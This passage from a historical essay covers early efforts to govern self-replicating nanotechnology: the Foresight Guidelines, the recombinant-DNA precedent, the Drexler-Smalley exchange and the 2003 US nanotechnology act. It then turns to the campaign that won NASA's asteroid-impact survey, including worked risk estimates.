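The drafters wanted developers to regulate themselves before governments imposed what they called "reflexive, or poorly informed controls". They left open whether more controls would be needed, which they thought would depend partly on how well the voluntary ones worked.

The drafters were more doubtful about treaties. They feared that if countries added molecular nanotechnology to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, only the United States and other rule-following nations would obey, and would fall behind economically and militarily. They wrote that a perfect ban might remove the danger, but one that was 99.99% effective would leave development to the 0.01% who evaded it. They acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides and, as a group, endorsed no treaty initiative.

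The argument about the 0.01% also counts against voluntary guidelines, since anyone willing to break a treaty can ignore advice too. The drafters could respond with Drexler's 1986 case for letting responsible people develop the technology first. But in the 2006 revision Jacobstein admitted that it was hard to agree on who the "responsible members" of the international community were.

The drafters expected the guidelines to eventually become specific enough to be legally enforced. They listed laboratory certification, random inspections, pressure from professional societies, insurance requirements and stiff penalties as possibilities. But, like Drexler, they worried that overly strict guidelines would drive research underground.

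Reynolds described the document as guidance for people who write regulations rather than as regulation. He thought it could also serve as a kind of inoculation. He wrote that Congress tends to discover a new technology through sensational press coverage and then legislate in a hurry, and that it would do less harm if somebody had already thought the subject through. The guidelines could achieve this modest aim even if no laboratory adopted them.

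### The recombinant-DNA precedent

The drafters openly took their model from biology. Jacobstein told his Stanford audience that they wanted something similar to the recombinant DNA guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Recombinant DNA is made by splicing together genes from different organisms. This is documented borrowing, in the terms used for the AI organizers.

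Scientists first published methods for splicing almost any DNA in 1972. Paul Berg was planning experiments with tumour viruses and the gut bacterium *E. coli*, but he agreed to wait after some colleagues feared that such work could create an infectious cancer. In 1974 he and other scientists called publicly for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to work out rules for resuming them. The rules combined sealed laboratories with bacteria too fragile to survive outside them. In 1976 the NIH adopted similar rules for the research it funded. Many private companies followed them voluntarily, and the NIH relaxed them as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated.

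The Foresight group concluded that "advance preparations are possible and can be effective". The technical part of the comparison with biotechnology is good. Making a replicator depend on an artificial vitamin serves the same purpose as using a fragile laboratory bacterium, since both are meant to prevent survival outside the laboratory. Jacobstein's January list of safeguards also included a sealed assembler laboratory.

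James Lewis, whose firm maintained Foresight's website, was friendly to the institute but thought the comparison with recombinant DNA failed on timing. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis 2009) points out that recombinant DNA already existed in 1975, whereas self-replicating nanotechnology was a visionary proposal that most scientists doubted. The biologists had stopped their own experiments and needed rules before they could resume, but nobody developing the basic tools of nanotechnology was waiting for advice on containing replicators.

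Lewis's objection explains much of what happened to the guidelines. After Asilomar, scientists who followed the rules could resume their research, but a chemist in 2000 would have gained nothing by signing the Foresight Guidelines and might have seemed to endorse assemblers. The NIH could also attach conditions to its grants, which Foresight could not do. James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, saw this problem and wanted "grant-making agencies, even military ones" to require a pledge of adherence before they funded advanced nanotechnology.

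It is also hard to say what the biology rules prevented. Lewis reported that in the 34 years after Asilomar nobody had documented a public-health hazard from recombinant DNA, and concluded that the scientists who had expected no significant risk were right. The rules let research continue and persuaded Congress to leave it alone, but their record doesn't show that voluntary rules can contain a truly dangerous replicator. Dyson drew a more reassuring lesson from the biology rules. He found the Foresight Guidelines "a bit too cautious", but noted that developers could relax them later, as the biologists had relaxed theirs.

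A defender of Foresight could answer that the guidelines were meant to prepare people early. Jacobstein welcomed them as an example of technologists taking responsibility long before the technology arrived. But Lewis thought serious discussion would have to wait until most people agreed the technology was at least likely to arrive soon. He saw a closer parallel to 1975 in the health risks of nanomaterials, which companies were already selling.

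### Scorecards and a longer view, 2004 to 2006

In 2004 Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines as version 4.0, which consisted of three scorecards, for professionals, industry and government. Users rated themselves from 0 to 5 on 27 statements, for a maximum of 135. He got the idea from self-assessment in corporate quality programmes, and hoped it would move the discussion from loose recommendations to compliance. Foresight added that precise scoring was unnecessary. A company that had nothing to do with replicators could give itself full marks on most of the statements about them.

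The larger change was a technical rule that designs for molecular manufacturing should not use self-replicating machines at all. Jacobstein added it after Drexler and Phoenix argued that factories could do without free-living replicators. He kept the older safeguards for anyone who built such machines anyway. Reynolds edited the draft and contributed an analysis by his law students, who found that existing arms-control treaties might not cover weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Version 4.0 therefore accepted that treaties could cover particular weapons, but still opposed treating the whole technology as a weapon.

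Jacobstein presented version 5 at a Foresight conference in October 2005, after many people, including Joy, had commented on it. Version 6 followed in April 2006, still marked as a draft. By then the title no longer included the word "molecular", and the text began with ordinary nanoscale science before moving on to molecular factories and replicators. Jacobstein also wrote more about deliberate attacks. He suggested that society might need an artificial "immune system" to detect and disable hostile replicators, and that the system might itself use replicators under outside control.

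Martine Rothblatt, who had commented on an earlier draft, complained in 2006 that almost half the guidelines dealt with self-replication, although their drafters considered it unnecessary and uneconomic. Her complaint also applies to the June 2000 version, in which at least eight of the twenty rules concern replicators or copying errors. She proposed a treaty organization with exclusive worldwide rights to make replicators. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that any defence against malicious replicators would need replicators of its own. If he was right, a complete ban would also rule out that defence, which is probably why Jacobstein allowed for replicators that cannot operate independently.

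### Who adopted the rules

The workshop's stated goal was for organizations that sponsored molecular nanotechnology research to endorse and adopt the guidelines. Zyvex became the first corporate supporter in June 2000, but its endorsement was hardly independent, since Merkle and Freitas both worked there and had helped draft the guidelines. Zyvex also had no replicators to apply them to. Companies that engineered biological replicators, such as Egea Biosciences, followed bioethics principles that Freitas and Merkle found considerably less restrictive than Foresight's guidelines.

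Jacobstein's history of the guidelines up to April 2006 lists seminars, conference talks and testimony, but no laboratory, funder or agency that adopted them. He wrote that "explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult", though he believed the guidelines had started a useful dialogue. No one who wrote about the guidelines at the time named a funder that took up Von Ehr's idea of a pledge.

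Official bodies did discuss related questions. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) includes the proceedings of a two-day workshop in March 2005 on whether responsible nanotechnology needed standards and guidelines. From July 2005, Foresight also took part in the American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. That work covered terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials, according to *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, but there was no working group on replicators.

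The guidelines came closest to official use in Congress. In 2003 their language influenced an amendment to a House bill. The amendment called for a study of safety standards covering encryption and the release of self-replicating machines, but the final law called for a much narrower study.

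## How Washington funded nanotechnology and handled the replicator warning

The House bill that the guidelines influenced was mainly about research funding. Its sponsors wanted a permanent legal basis for federal nanotechnology research, on which agencies already spent more than $700 million a year. Little of this money went to assemblers, so officials could fund nanotechnology generously and treat the warning about replicators as a separate matter.

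### Drexler before Gore's subcommittee

Drexler testified to Congress in 1992, a year before a House committee heard the results of the asteroid workshop. He spoke at a hearing on "New Technologies for a Sustainable World" held by Senator Al Gore's subcommittee on science, technology and space. In the passages that Reynolds quotes, Drexler promised that molecular nanotechnology would be cleaner and more efficient than any existing industry. Like farms and forests, he said, it would turn sunlight and carbon dioxide into products, and so remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it released.

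These claims are about benefits, as one would expect at a hearing on sustainability. They show that Drexler had access to legislators, but they don't count as public testimony about the danger, which is the lowest of the four rungs.

Other officials were interested too. Reynolds lists a 1991 report on miniaturization by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which discussed the strategic importance of nanotechnology, and a 1993 White House report to the president. He also cites a 1992 press report that Japan's trade ministry was putting $200 million into the field. Foreign competition was a good argument for funding nanotechnology whether or not Drexler was right about assemblers.

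Foresight kept some contact with Gore's circle. In April 2002, Leon Fuerth, who had been Vice President Gore's national security adviser, warned enthusiasts at a Foresight gathering that most Americans would not accept an elite uploading itself into computers.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 at the California Institute of Technology, where Feynman had given his 1959 lecture. He asked Congress for about $500 million for the first year, up from roughly $270 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), no other country had yet set up a formal national nanotechnology programme.

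Federal nanotechnology funding grew quickly. The philosopher George Khushf (2004), in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology*, put it at $774 million in 2003, $64 million more than planned, and gave a projection of $849 million for the following year. NASA's asteroid searches had cost less than $2 million in 1998, though that money went to work on the danger itself, whereas the nanotechnology money was for developing a technology.

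Khushf describes three competing definitions of nanotechnology. Drexler meant manufacturing with assemblers. Many researchers, some of them rather cynically, meant any work on structures between 1 and 100 billionths of a metre across, which would include most of chemistry and arguably all of biology. The initiative's leaders wanted a definition in between, based on the new properties and opportunities that appear at that scale.

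The broad definition made it easier for scientists to qualify for the new money. Khushf reported that some redescribed their projects to do so, and that sceptics thought the label existed mainly to attract funding. He placed assemblers well outside mainstream research and knew of no company but Zyvex that aimed to build them. But he noted that the public was likely to think of nanotechnology in Drexler's terms, and that people associated with molecular manufacturing had testified to Congress and often appeared in the press.

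The official language was not hostile to Drexler. The title of the government's 1999 brochure, *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, would have suited one of his books. The initiative's plan mentioned creating large structures "with fundamentally new molecular organization", a phrase Peterson later quoted to Congress to describe her own subject. But the technical goals did not include the assembler, which made grants for assembler research harder to get.

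### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, the chemist who had called Drexler almost a bystander at his own meetings, was also a leading advocate of federal funding. He worked at Rice University and had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In September 2001 he published "Of Chemistry, Love, and Nanobots" in *Scientific American*.

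Smalley began with the problem of scale that had led Drexler to replicators. At a billion atoms per second, one assembler would need about 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in twelve grams of carbon. But an assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself every second, and after a minute the resulting 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) machines could place the same number of atoms in half a millisecond. Smalley took the power of such machines seriously, but argued that nobody could ever build one.

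Smalley's first objection became known as the "fat fingers" problem. In a chemical reaction, how each atom behaves depends on all the atoms around it. He concluded that an assembler would have to control every atom in the reaction at once, perhaps five to fifteen, with a separate manipulator for each. But the manipulators would also be made of atoms, and that many wouldn't fit in such a tiny space.

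The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom bonded to a manipulator strongly enough to be carried might stay bonded when the machine tried to release it. Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world".

Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied later that year through the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing that many reactions involve only two reactants. A machine could hold one still on a surface and bring up the other on the end of a single tool, and experimenters had already done similar things with the tips of scanning tunnelling microscopes. The machine would have to steer only some of the atoms, because ordinary chemical forces would guide the others. They accepted that stickiness would rule out some reactions, but saw no reason to think it would rule out all of them.

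Their best evidence was the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins. It joins smaller molecules in an order set by genetic instructions, and neither the "fat fingers" problem nor the "sticky fingers" problem stops it. If the two problems were fundamental, ribosomes could not work either.

They also complained that Smalley had assumed the machines would run a thousand times faster than *Nanosystems* proposed, a speed at which they would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. At Drexler's speed, the copying that Smalley said would take a minute would take almost 17 hours. The correction was fair, but it didn't address Smalley's objection about fingers.

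### What the two men conceded

Drexler wrote Smalley two open letters in 2003. In April he accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, writing that nobody had proposed "Smalley fingers" and that the real proposals were closer to enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions in cells. In July he complained that Smalley had not answered and had publicly contradicted himself about building things atom by atom. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the April letter on 1 December with Smalley's reply and another response from each man.

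Smalley apologized for any offence and credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology. He agreed that the fingers he had described could not work and that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. This was a real concession, because he had earlier dismissed self-replicating nanobots on the basis of supposedly universal limits.

But Smalley then asked where a nanobot would get its enzymes and how it would repair them. He argued that all known enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Machines that worked in water could therefore make only the sort of thing that living cells make. To claim more, Drexler had to name an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, and Smalley thought chemists had been missing any such chemistry for centuries.

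Drexler answered that the machines in *Nanosystems* would not use enzymes or depend on liquids. They would prevent most unwanted reactions by holding reactive molecules apart until the moment of contact, and they could reliably carry out about a million steps per second. He conceded that the first assemblers might have to work in solution and build better ones. He saw the rest as a systems engineering problem.

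Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually give the wrong product, and that Drexler was living in "a pretend world" where atoms moved as a computer program directed.

Drexler had the stronger argument about impossibility, because the ribosome shows that machines can assemble molecules in a programmed order. But it doesn't show that a machine can build diamond or metal parts without water, so Smalley was reasonable to demand a specific chemistry. Drexler could offer calculations but no working reaction cycle. Khushf thought the quarrel was partly between disciplines, with chemists on one side and computer scientists and systems engineers on the other.

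Each man also accused the other of putting the field at risk. Drexler thought the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had held back American progress and confused the discussion of real long-term security threats. Smalley accused Drexler and his allies of frightening children with replicators, which he said could never exist. He feared for public support, and a public afraid of replicators might well turn against the ordinary nanoscale research he wanted the government to fund. Drexler replied that if the long-term risks were real, research was all the more important.

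### The House hearing of April 2003

The House Science Committee held a hearing on these questions on 9 April 2003, the same month as Drexler's first letter. Its chairman, the New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert, had introduced the nanotechnology bill in February with Mike Honda, a California Democrat. In a background paper for the hearing, included in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the staff mentioned Joy's article and Crichton's *Prey*, and added that many experts considered Joy's predictions science fiction. Boehlert told the witnesses that he didn't share the fear of gray goo, but worried that the debate itself might turn into gray goo.

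Peterson, speaking for Foresight, asked the committee to distinguish existing nanoparticles from molecular manufacturing, which was perhaps two decades away and which she expected to matter far more. She referred to Foresight's draft safety rules when discussing accidents, but she was more worried about deliberate abuse. Her examples were fast production of ordinary weapons, surveillance by dictatorships using tiny sensors, and new weapons resembling "smart" chemical ones.

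She opposed any delay, for a reason that went beyond Drexler's 1986 argument. She argued that a project started then would have to be large, so other countries could see and monitor it. As laboratory tools improved everywhere, a later project could be small enough to hide. She therefore thought the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project under international observation, which could succeed in 10 to 15 years. Her reasoning is plausible if assemblers are feasible, though it also supported the project that Foresight most wanted the government to fund.

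Peterson's one request for the bill was a feasibility review, in which supporters and critics would present their technical cases to unbiased physicists. Until somebody settled whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, she argued, the country could neither fund a serious project nor study its consequences properly. She told the committee that in more than 20 years she had found no substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing, which implies that she didn't count Smalley's. Her choice of physicists was also odd, because the best-known objections came from chemists.

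Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a federally funded centre at Rice on the environmental effects of nanotechnology, told the members that none of the initiative's technical goals involved self-replicating machines and that most academic researchers saw serious problems with the idea. She wanted the money spent instead on studying the long-term effects of nanoparticles on the body, because very little was known about them and nanoparticles were already in cosmetics. Peterson agreed that this work needed more funding, but argued that fear of the more distant technology was already spreading to near-term nanotechnology, so a feasibility review would help both.

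Kurzweil took replicators more seriously than Colvin did, and called self-replication the source of the greatest dangers in the world. He thought Foresight's rules would prevent accidents, and recommended investing in defences against deliberate attacks. His example was computer viruses, which had remained only a nuisance because defenders kept up with the attackers.

Langdon Winner, a political scientist, objected to comparing replicators with computer viruses, because a virus stays inside computers while a replicator could enter bodies and the biosphere. He preferred technologies with reversible effects, and wanted small panels of ordinary citizens to examine them. His objection is a good one, since a defender against computer viruses can lose many times and learn from it, but there might be no second chance with a fast replicator.

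### Brad Sherman and superhuman intelligence

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, asked the most unusual questions. He told the witnesses that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe", since human intelligence had produced the atomic bomb. He said nanotechnology might lead to a new kind of intelligence, through genetic engineering, computers or a mix of the two, and wondered whether it would be humanity's child or its competitor.

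In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, Sherman explained why he connected the subjects. He had once seen "wet" nanotechnology (bioengineering) and "dry" nanotechnology (computer engineering) as competing to create a superior species. He later thought combinations of the two were more likely, and that enhanced humans would arrive before anything that replaced them.

At the hearing, Sherman asked each witness how many years it would take nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 and Colvin said 45. Peterson guessed 25 to 30 and was surprised that the question had come up in Congress. Winner hoped it would never happen and doubted that the public would want to pay for it. The answers are worth little as forecasts, because nobody gave any reasoning and Sherman had invited the witnesses to choose a number so distant that nobody could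 hold them to it. But they show that a House committee had publicly discussed superhuman AI by the spring of 2003, as part of a discussion of nanotechnology.

Sherman followed up when the committee amended the bill on 1 May. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003), members accepted his amendment to include "nonhuman intelligence" in the research on social and ethical concerns. They rejected another that would have reserved 5% of the research budget for such work, or about $118 million of the $2.36 billion the bill authorized over three years. Kurzweil had told them that the Human Genome Project spent 3 to 5% of its budget on social and ethical concerns.

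The National Science Foundation had invited research on the social effects of nanotechnology in 2001 but received few proposals and funded none, which suggested that good intentions would not be enough. Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, did not get a fixed share of funding but did get yearly reports on what agencies were doing about these concerns, according to the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003).

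The full House debated the bill for almost three hours on 7 May. The American Institute of Physics news report *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) describes nearly universal support for nanotechnology and a discussion centred on its possible effects on society. The bill passed by 405 votes to 19.

### The studies in the 2003 Act

Boehlert brought the Senate's version to the House on 20 November, and President George W. Bush signed it into law on 3 December, two days after the last exchange between Drexler and Smalley appeared. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), as printed in the Congressional Record, authorizes a total of about $3.68 billion in spending by five agencies for 2005 to 2008. Less than 1% of that was for the Environmental Protection Agency.

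Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to review the whole programme every three years, and added two one-time studies to the first review. It also told the programme's managers to consider certain concerns as the technology developed.

| Subject | What Congress ordered |
|---|---|
| Molecular self-assembly | A study of whether it could make materials and devices at the molecular scale |
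| Self-replicating nanoscale machines, and their release into nature | A study of the need for standards, guidelines or strategies |
| Encryption and defensive technologies | The same study of standards |
| Use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence or develop AI | The same study of standards |
| AI "which exceeds human capacity" | Attention to the ethical and social concerns during development |

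The safety study in the final text was close to what Foresight had wanted. It still covered release into nature and encryption, both subjects of the Foresight Guidelines, so it was not much narrower than the study in the House amendment. With it, the replicator warning reached the second rung, a commissioned study.

Foresight had less success with its request for a feasibility review. Peterson had asked for a review of molecular manufacturing, but Congress ordered one on molecular self-assembly, in which drifting molecules join by themselves because their shapes and charges fit. Chemists already knew that this happened, so the Research Council could have answered the question as written without considering an assembler.

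Within a week of the signing, Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) protested that Congress had left out molecular manufacturing and urged readers to ask their representatives for a proper feasibility study.

Congress also set up continuing research on the ethical, legal and environmental effects of nanotechnology. This fell short of the third rung, a funded programme, because the Act reserved no minimum amount for the research and did not require any of it to deal with replicators. Agencies could spend all the research money on nanoparticles.

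### The 2006 review

The National Academies published the first review, which was due by 10 June 2005, in 2006. *A Matter of Size* reprinted both of Congress's orders. It found that self-assembly could make simple materials and devices, but probably not complex ones in large numbers, because errors accumulate as the number of parts grows. For example, if each step succeeded 999 times in 1,000, a device that needed 10,000 steps would come out right only about once in 22,000 attempts.

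The reviewers also examined Drexler's kind of manufacturing, although the wording of the order did not require it. Smalley had called it impossible, but the reviewers concluded only that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. They therefore could not say which line of research would lead to such systems. They recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations.

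Both sides could find something to like in this, since the official examination had refuted neither Drexler's calculations nor Smalley's central complaint that nobody had demonstrated the chemistry. But Peterson had wanted a verdict that would force policymakers to act, and a finding that the matter was still unpredictable gave them no reason to hurry.

The Act's spending authorizations expired after the 2008 fiscal year, although the Congressional Research Service notes that many of its other provisions have no expiry date. Congress later changed the reviews from every three years to every four. The current text of U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which includes amendments up to December 2022, requires no further study of replicators but still contains the instruction to consider AI that exceeds human capacity.

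## How astronomers won an official study of the impact hazard, 1980 to 1992

The House of Representatives asked NASA to study asteroid impacts in 1990, thirteen years before Congress ordered its study of self-replicating machines. A few specialists had understood the danger for much longer. In 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth from the first three that astronomers had seen come close. In the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what to do if the asteroid Icarus were on a collision course, but according to Chapman the project "led nowhere".

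By 1980 the scientific case was much stronger. Apollo astronauts had brought back Moon rocks, and once geologists had dated them they could turn a count of lunar craters into a rate of impacts. The Alvarez team then published a paper on a layer of iridium they had found at Gubbio in Italy, in rock from the time when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, and they concluded that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth and wrapped it in dust. The dust explained how a single impact could kill on every continent. The crater itself, buried at Chicxulub in Mexico, gained general recognition only in 1991, after the House had made its request.

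### An unfinished report from Snowmass

The Snowmass workshop of July 1981 grew out of the retreat that NASA's advisers had held on Martha's Vineyard the previous summer. Barney Oliver, a vice-president of Hewlett-Packard, was one of the people who proposed the asteroid hazard as a topic there. Shoemaker chaired the workshop, which brought together astronomers, geologists, aerospace engineers and military experts. Frank Asaro represented the Alvarez team. Chapman worked in a small group that tried to express the danger in a way that let people compare it with other natural disasters. Gehrels presented his plan for Spacewatch, a telescope to search for asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. Participants also discussed using nuclear explosives to destroy an approaching object.

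Over the following months the members wrote a 90-page draft, which NASA meant to release. Chapman later interviewed Shoemaker, other members and the NASA official in charge, and concluded that the report never came out mainly because Shoemaker had taken on too much work and didn't finish it. Some people suspected that NASA had held it back because of the nuclear explosives, and one member, George Wetherill of the Carnegie Institution, had worried that promoting nuclear weapons in space could destabilize the Cold War. Shoemaker published his impact rates in a review article in 1983, but the campaign had no official document to cite for the rest of the decade.

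Spacewatch did more for the campaign in those years. Earlier searchers had used photographic plates, but Gehrels's 0.9-metre telescope in Arizona used electronic detectors, and its software picked out asteroids by their motion against the stars. This made a survey of the whole population practical. Morrison told a reporter for Time's *Look Out* that the project would have been "completely impossible" with photography 10 or 15 years earlier.

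Other scientists were not always welcoming. When Chapman and Morrison offered a paper on the present-day hazard to a 1988 conference on mass extinctions, the organizers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distract from a sober discussion of the past. After the two men appealed, the organizers allowed them a poster but not a talk.

### Asteroid 1989 FC

On 23 March 1989 an asteroid passed less than 400,000 miles (about 640,000 km) from the Earth, and nobody saw it until it had gone by. A NASA press release called this a near miss, and newspapers around the world repeated it. In 1990 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), the main professional society of aerospace engineers, warned in *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* that the Earth had been at the same point "only six hours earlier".

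The six-hour figure restates the miss distance as a time. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 km per second, so in six hours it covers about 640,000 km, or about 1.7 times the distance to the Moon. Many asteroids come much closer without anyone noticing. Chapman also points out that the asteroid's orbit doesn't quite cross the Earth's, so a different arrival time would not have caused a collision.

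The engineers estimated that 1989 FC was between a fifth of a mile and half a mile wide, and that an impact would have released the energy of 1,000 to 2,500 megatons of TNT. In a crowded region it could have killed millions of people. It was too small to cause the worldwide catastrophe that worried the astronomers most, but it had a date and a name, which made it much easier to talk about than an average over half a million years.

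Three months later, on 26 June, Morrison briefed House staff members at the invitation of the House Space Caucus. They included Terry Dawson, who worked on the staff of the House science committee for George Brown, a California Democrat. Brown was the committee's chairman by early 1993, and the 2005 survey Act is named after him. Chapman credits Dawson with a "pivotal role" in keeping the subject before Congress until the Republicans took control of the House in 1995.

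### The engineers' paper and the House request

In April 1990 the AIAA board approved its position paper, which recommended a systematic programme to find asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and calculate their paths. Existing searches found only 10 to 20 a year, and Shoemaker thought more than 1,000 at least half a mile wide remained undiscovered. Helin, who had begun a search with him at Palomar Mountain in 1973, suggested three or four more telescopes at $2 million to $3 million each.

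The engineers also wanted a study of how to deflect or destroy an asteroid. They thought much of the technology already existed, particularly in the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile-defence programme that critics called Star Wars. They hoped the United States and the Soviet Union would lead the work together, because relations between them were better than at any time since the 1920s.

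Much of the paper's information came from the astronomers. The engineers cited private communications from Shoemaker and Helin. Their estimate of the average person's risk, which they compared to that of an aeroplane trip, came from Morrison's House briefing. Congress therefore heard some of the same numbers again, this time from a professional society with no telescopes to fund, although some of its members might well have hoped to build the interceptors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defend Earth in the Cosmic Shooting Gallery* assured readers that the institute was not being alarmist and that only the ability to do something about the danger was new.

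AIAA lobbied Congress, and Dawson drafted a passage for NASA's authorization bill at Brown's request. The text, dated 26 September 1990 and reprinted in *Introduction*, directed NASA to hold two workshops and suggested holding them within a year of the bill's passage. The workshops matched the engineers' two recommendations, in the same order. The first would design a programme for finding asteroids much faster and specify its costs, schedule and equipment. The second would define ways to deflect or destroy asteroids.

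The committee acted before any peer-reviewed journal had published a technical article on the modern hazard. The first came out in 1992, by Chapman's account. Brown and Dawson could rely on Shoemaker's published impact rates, but their evidence of the danger to people alive today was mostly conference abstracts, a popular book and the word of a few respected scientists.

The astronomers also faced ridicule. In December 1989 a mistranslated wire story led Chinese television to announce that an asteroid was about to hit the country. Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about impacts in a speech to the AIAA. A congressional aide told Time that there had been "a high giggle factor" at first. For such a subject, two workshops were probably the right amount to ask for, since they cost little and left the decision on telescopes for later.

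### Why one kilometre

NASA gave the matter to Jurgen Rahe, who appointed Morrison to run the detection workshop and John Rather to run the one on interception. Rahe and Rather, both from NASA headquarters, also sat on Morrison's panel, as did Helin and Brian Marsden, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics. Rahe insisted on foreign members, and the panel included scientists from Australia, Finland, France, India and the Soviet Union. It met three times between June and November 1991. NASA's catalogue lists Morrison as the author of the panel's report and dates it 25 January 1992.

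The panel concentrated on objects at least 1 km across because the impact of a large asteroid throws so much fine dust into the stratosphere that temperatures fall worldwide and crops fail. A smaller asteroid can flatten a city or devastate a whole country, but the damage stays in one region. In *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, the panel gave an estimate by NASA scientist Brian Toon, based on climate models of nuclear winter. Toon calculated that about 10 billion tonnes of very fine dust would have an effect similar to nuclear winter, and that an object 1 to 1.5 km wide could raise this much if it struck at 30 km per second.

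Other scientists preferred a higher threshold, and 2 km was the most common figure at a conference in California in the summer of 1991. The panel thought the true value was almost certainly between 0.5 and 5 km, probably near 2 km, and unlikely to be below 1 km. A target of 1 km was therefore cautious. The National Academies later estimated that worldwide damage becomes possible at a size of about 2 to 3 km, but still called the minimum uncertain.

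The panel was less careful about energy. In its final chapter it paired a diameter of 1 km with an impact of more than a million megatons. A stony ball 1 km across weighs about 1.6 billion tonnes, and at 20 km per second its energy is

½mv² = ½ × (1.6 × 10¹² kg) × (20,000 m/s)² ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ joules,

or about 75,000 megatons. In a draft chapter of the following year, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, matched a million megatons to an object about 2 km wide, which is much closer. The mistake doesn't affect the case for the survey, because a telescope that can find a 1 km asteroid will also find larger ones.

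### Six telescopes and twenty-five years

The panel proposed to find asteroids long before their final approach. A near-Earth asteroid comes fairly close every few years, so astronomers can find it on an earlier pass, calculate its orbit and check whether it will hit Earth in the next few centuries. To do this within a reasonable time, they have to detect asteroids up to about 200 million km away, roughly at the inner edge of the main asteroid belt. At that distance a dark object 1 km wide is about two and a half million times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye, but a ground-based telescope with a 2-metre mirror can detect it. Radar doesn't reach nearly that far, and a telescope in orbit would be needlessly expensive.

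The six proposed telescopes had 2.5-metre mirrors and would together cover about a seventh of the sky each month, from both hemispheres. Using a recent Princeton proposal as a guide, the panel allowed $8 million for each telescope, including $1 million for detectors and $1 million for computers. The six came to $48 million, and a coordinating centre brought the total to $50 million.

The running costs are less clear. The panel's executive summary gives a figure of about $10 million a year, but the last chapter of its report lists up to $2 million for each of the six sites, $2 million for the centre and $2 million for follow-up observations, for a total of $13 million to $16 million. The chapter's closing estimate of $10 million to $15 million is closer to that total. The panel expected other countries to pay more than half, and proposed that new NASA spending start at $3 million in 1993,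 peak at $8 million and total $47 million over eight years.

The panel promised that this money would make the search much faster. Astronomers had found fewer than 10% of an estimated 2,000 asteroids larger than 1 km. At the existing pace, a nearly complete census would take "several centuries", although the executive summary gives "more than a century". In the panel's computer simulation, the new network found 91% of the dangerous asteroids in 25 years, most of them in the first ten.

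Long-period comets were harder. They spend nearly all their time far from the Sun, so astronomers cannot list them in advance and may get only months of warning. The panel thought comets might account for a quarter of the largest impacts, and that the survey would catch 35% of those over 1 km at least three months before they arrived. Together these figures give

(0.91 × 0.75) + (0.35 × 0.25) ≈ 0.77,

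close to the 75% reduction in risk that the panel claimed for the survey.

Finding an asteroid does not stop it. The panel put the chance that the survey would find a large asteroid threatening the Earth within the next century or two at less than 1%. By far the most likely result was therefore a list of harmless objects, and the "reduction in risk" would consist only of knowing that most of the possible impactors were going to miss. If the survey did find a real threat, people would have decades to deal with it.

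### The yearly chance of dying in an impact

Chapman and Morrison worked on a technical article about the hazard for several years. They first planned it for *Scientific American* and then sent it to *Science*, which rejected it without sending it for review. *Nature* published it in early 1994. Morrison and colleagues had already described its approach in their draft chapter. Chapman and Morrison defined a global catastrophe much as the 1992 report had, as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and chose 1.5 km as the most likely threshold size for an impact to cause one. In the draft chapter, impacts above a slightly larger threshold occur every 500,000 years on average.

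The same calculation as in the 1992 report gives each person a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of dying this way in any year, or 1 in 20,000 over a century. The weakest part of this estimate is the frequency of impacts, which the 1992 panel thought might be up to twice as high as it had assumed, or ten times lower. The table shows how the risk changes across that range if a quarter of the population dies in each impact.

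| Average interval between impacts | Chance of death per year | Chance of death per century |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500,000 years | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 4,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 5,000,000 years | 1 in 20,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The death toll matters less, because even an impact that killed everyone would only multiply these risks by four.

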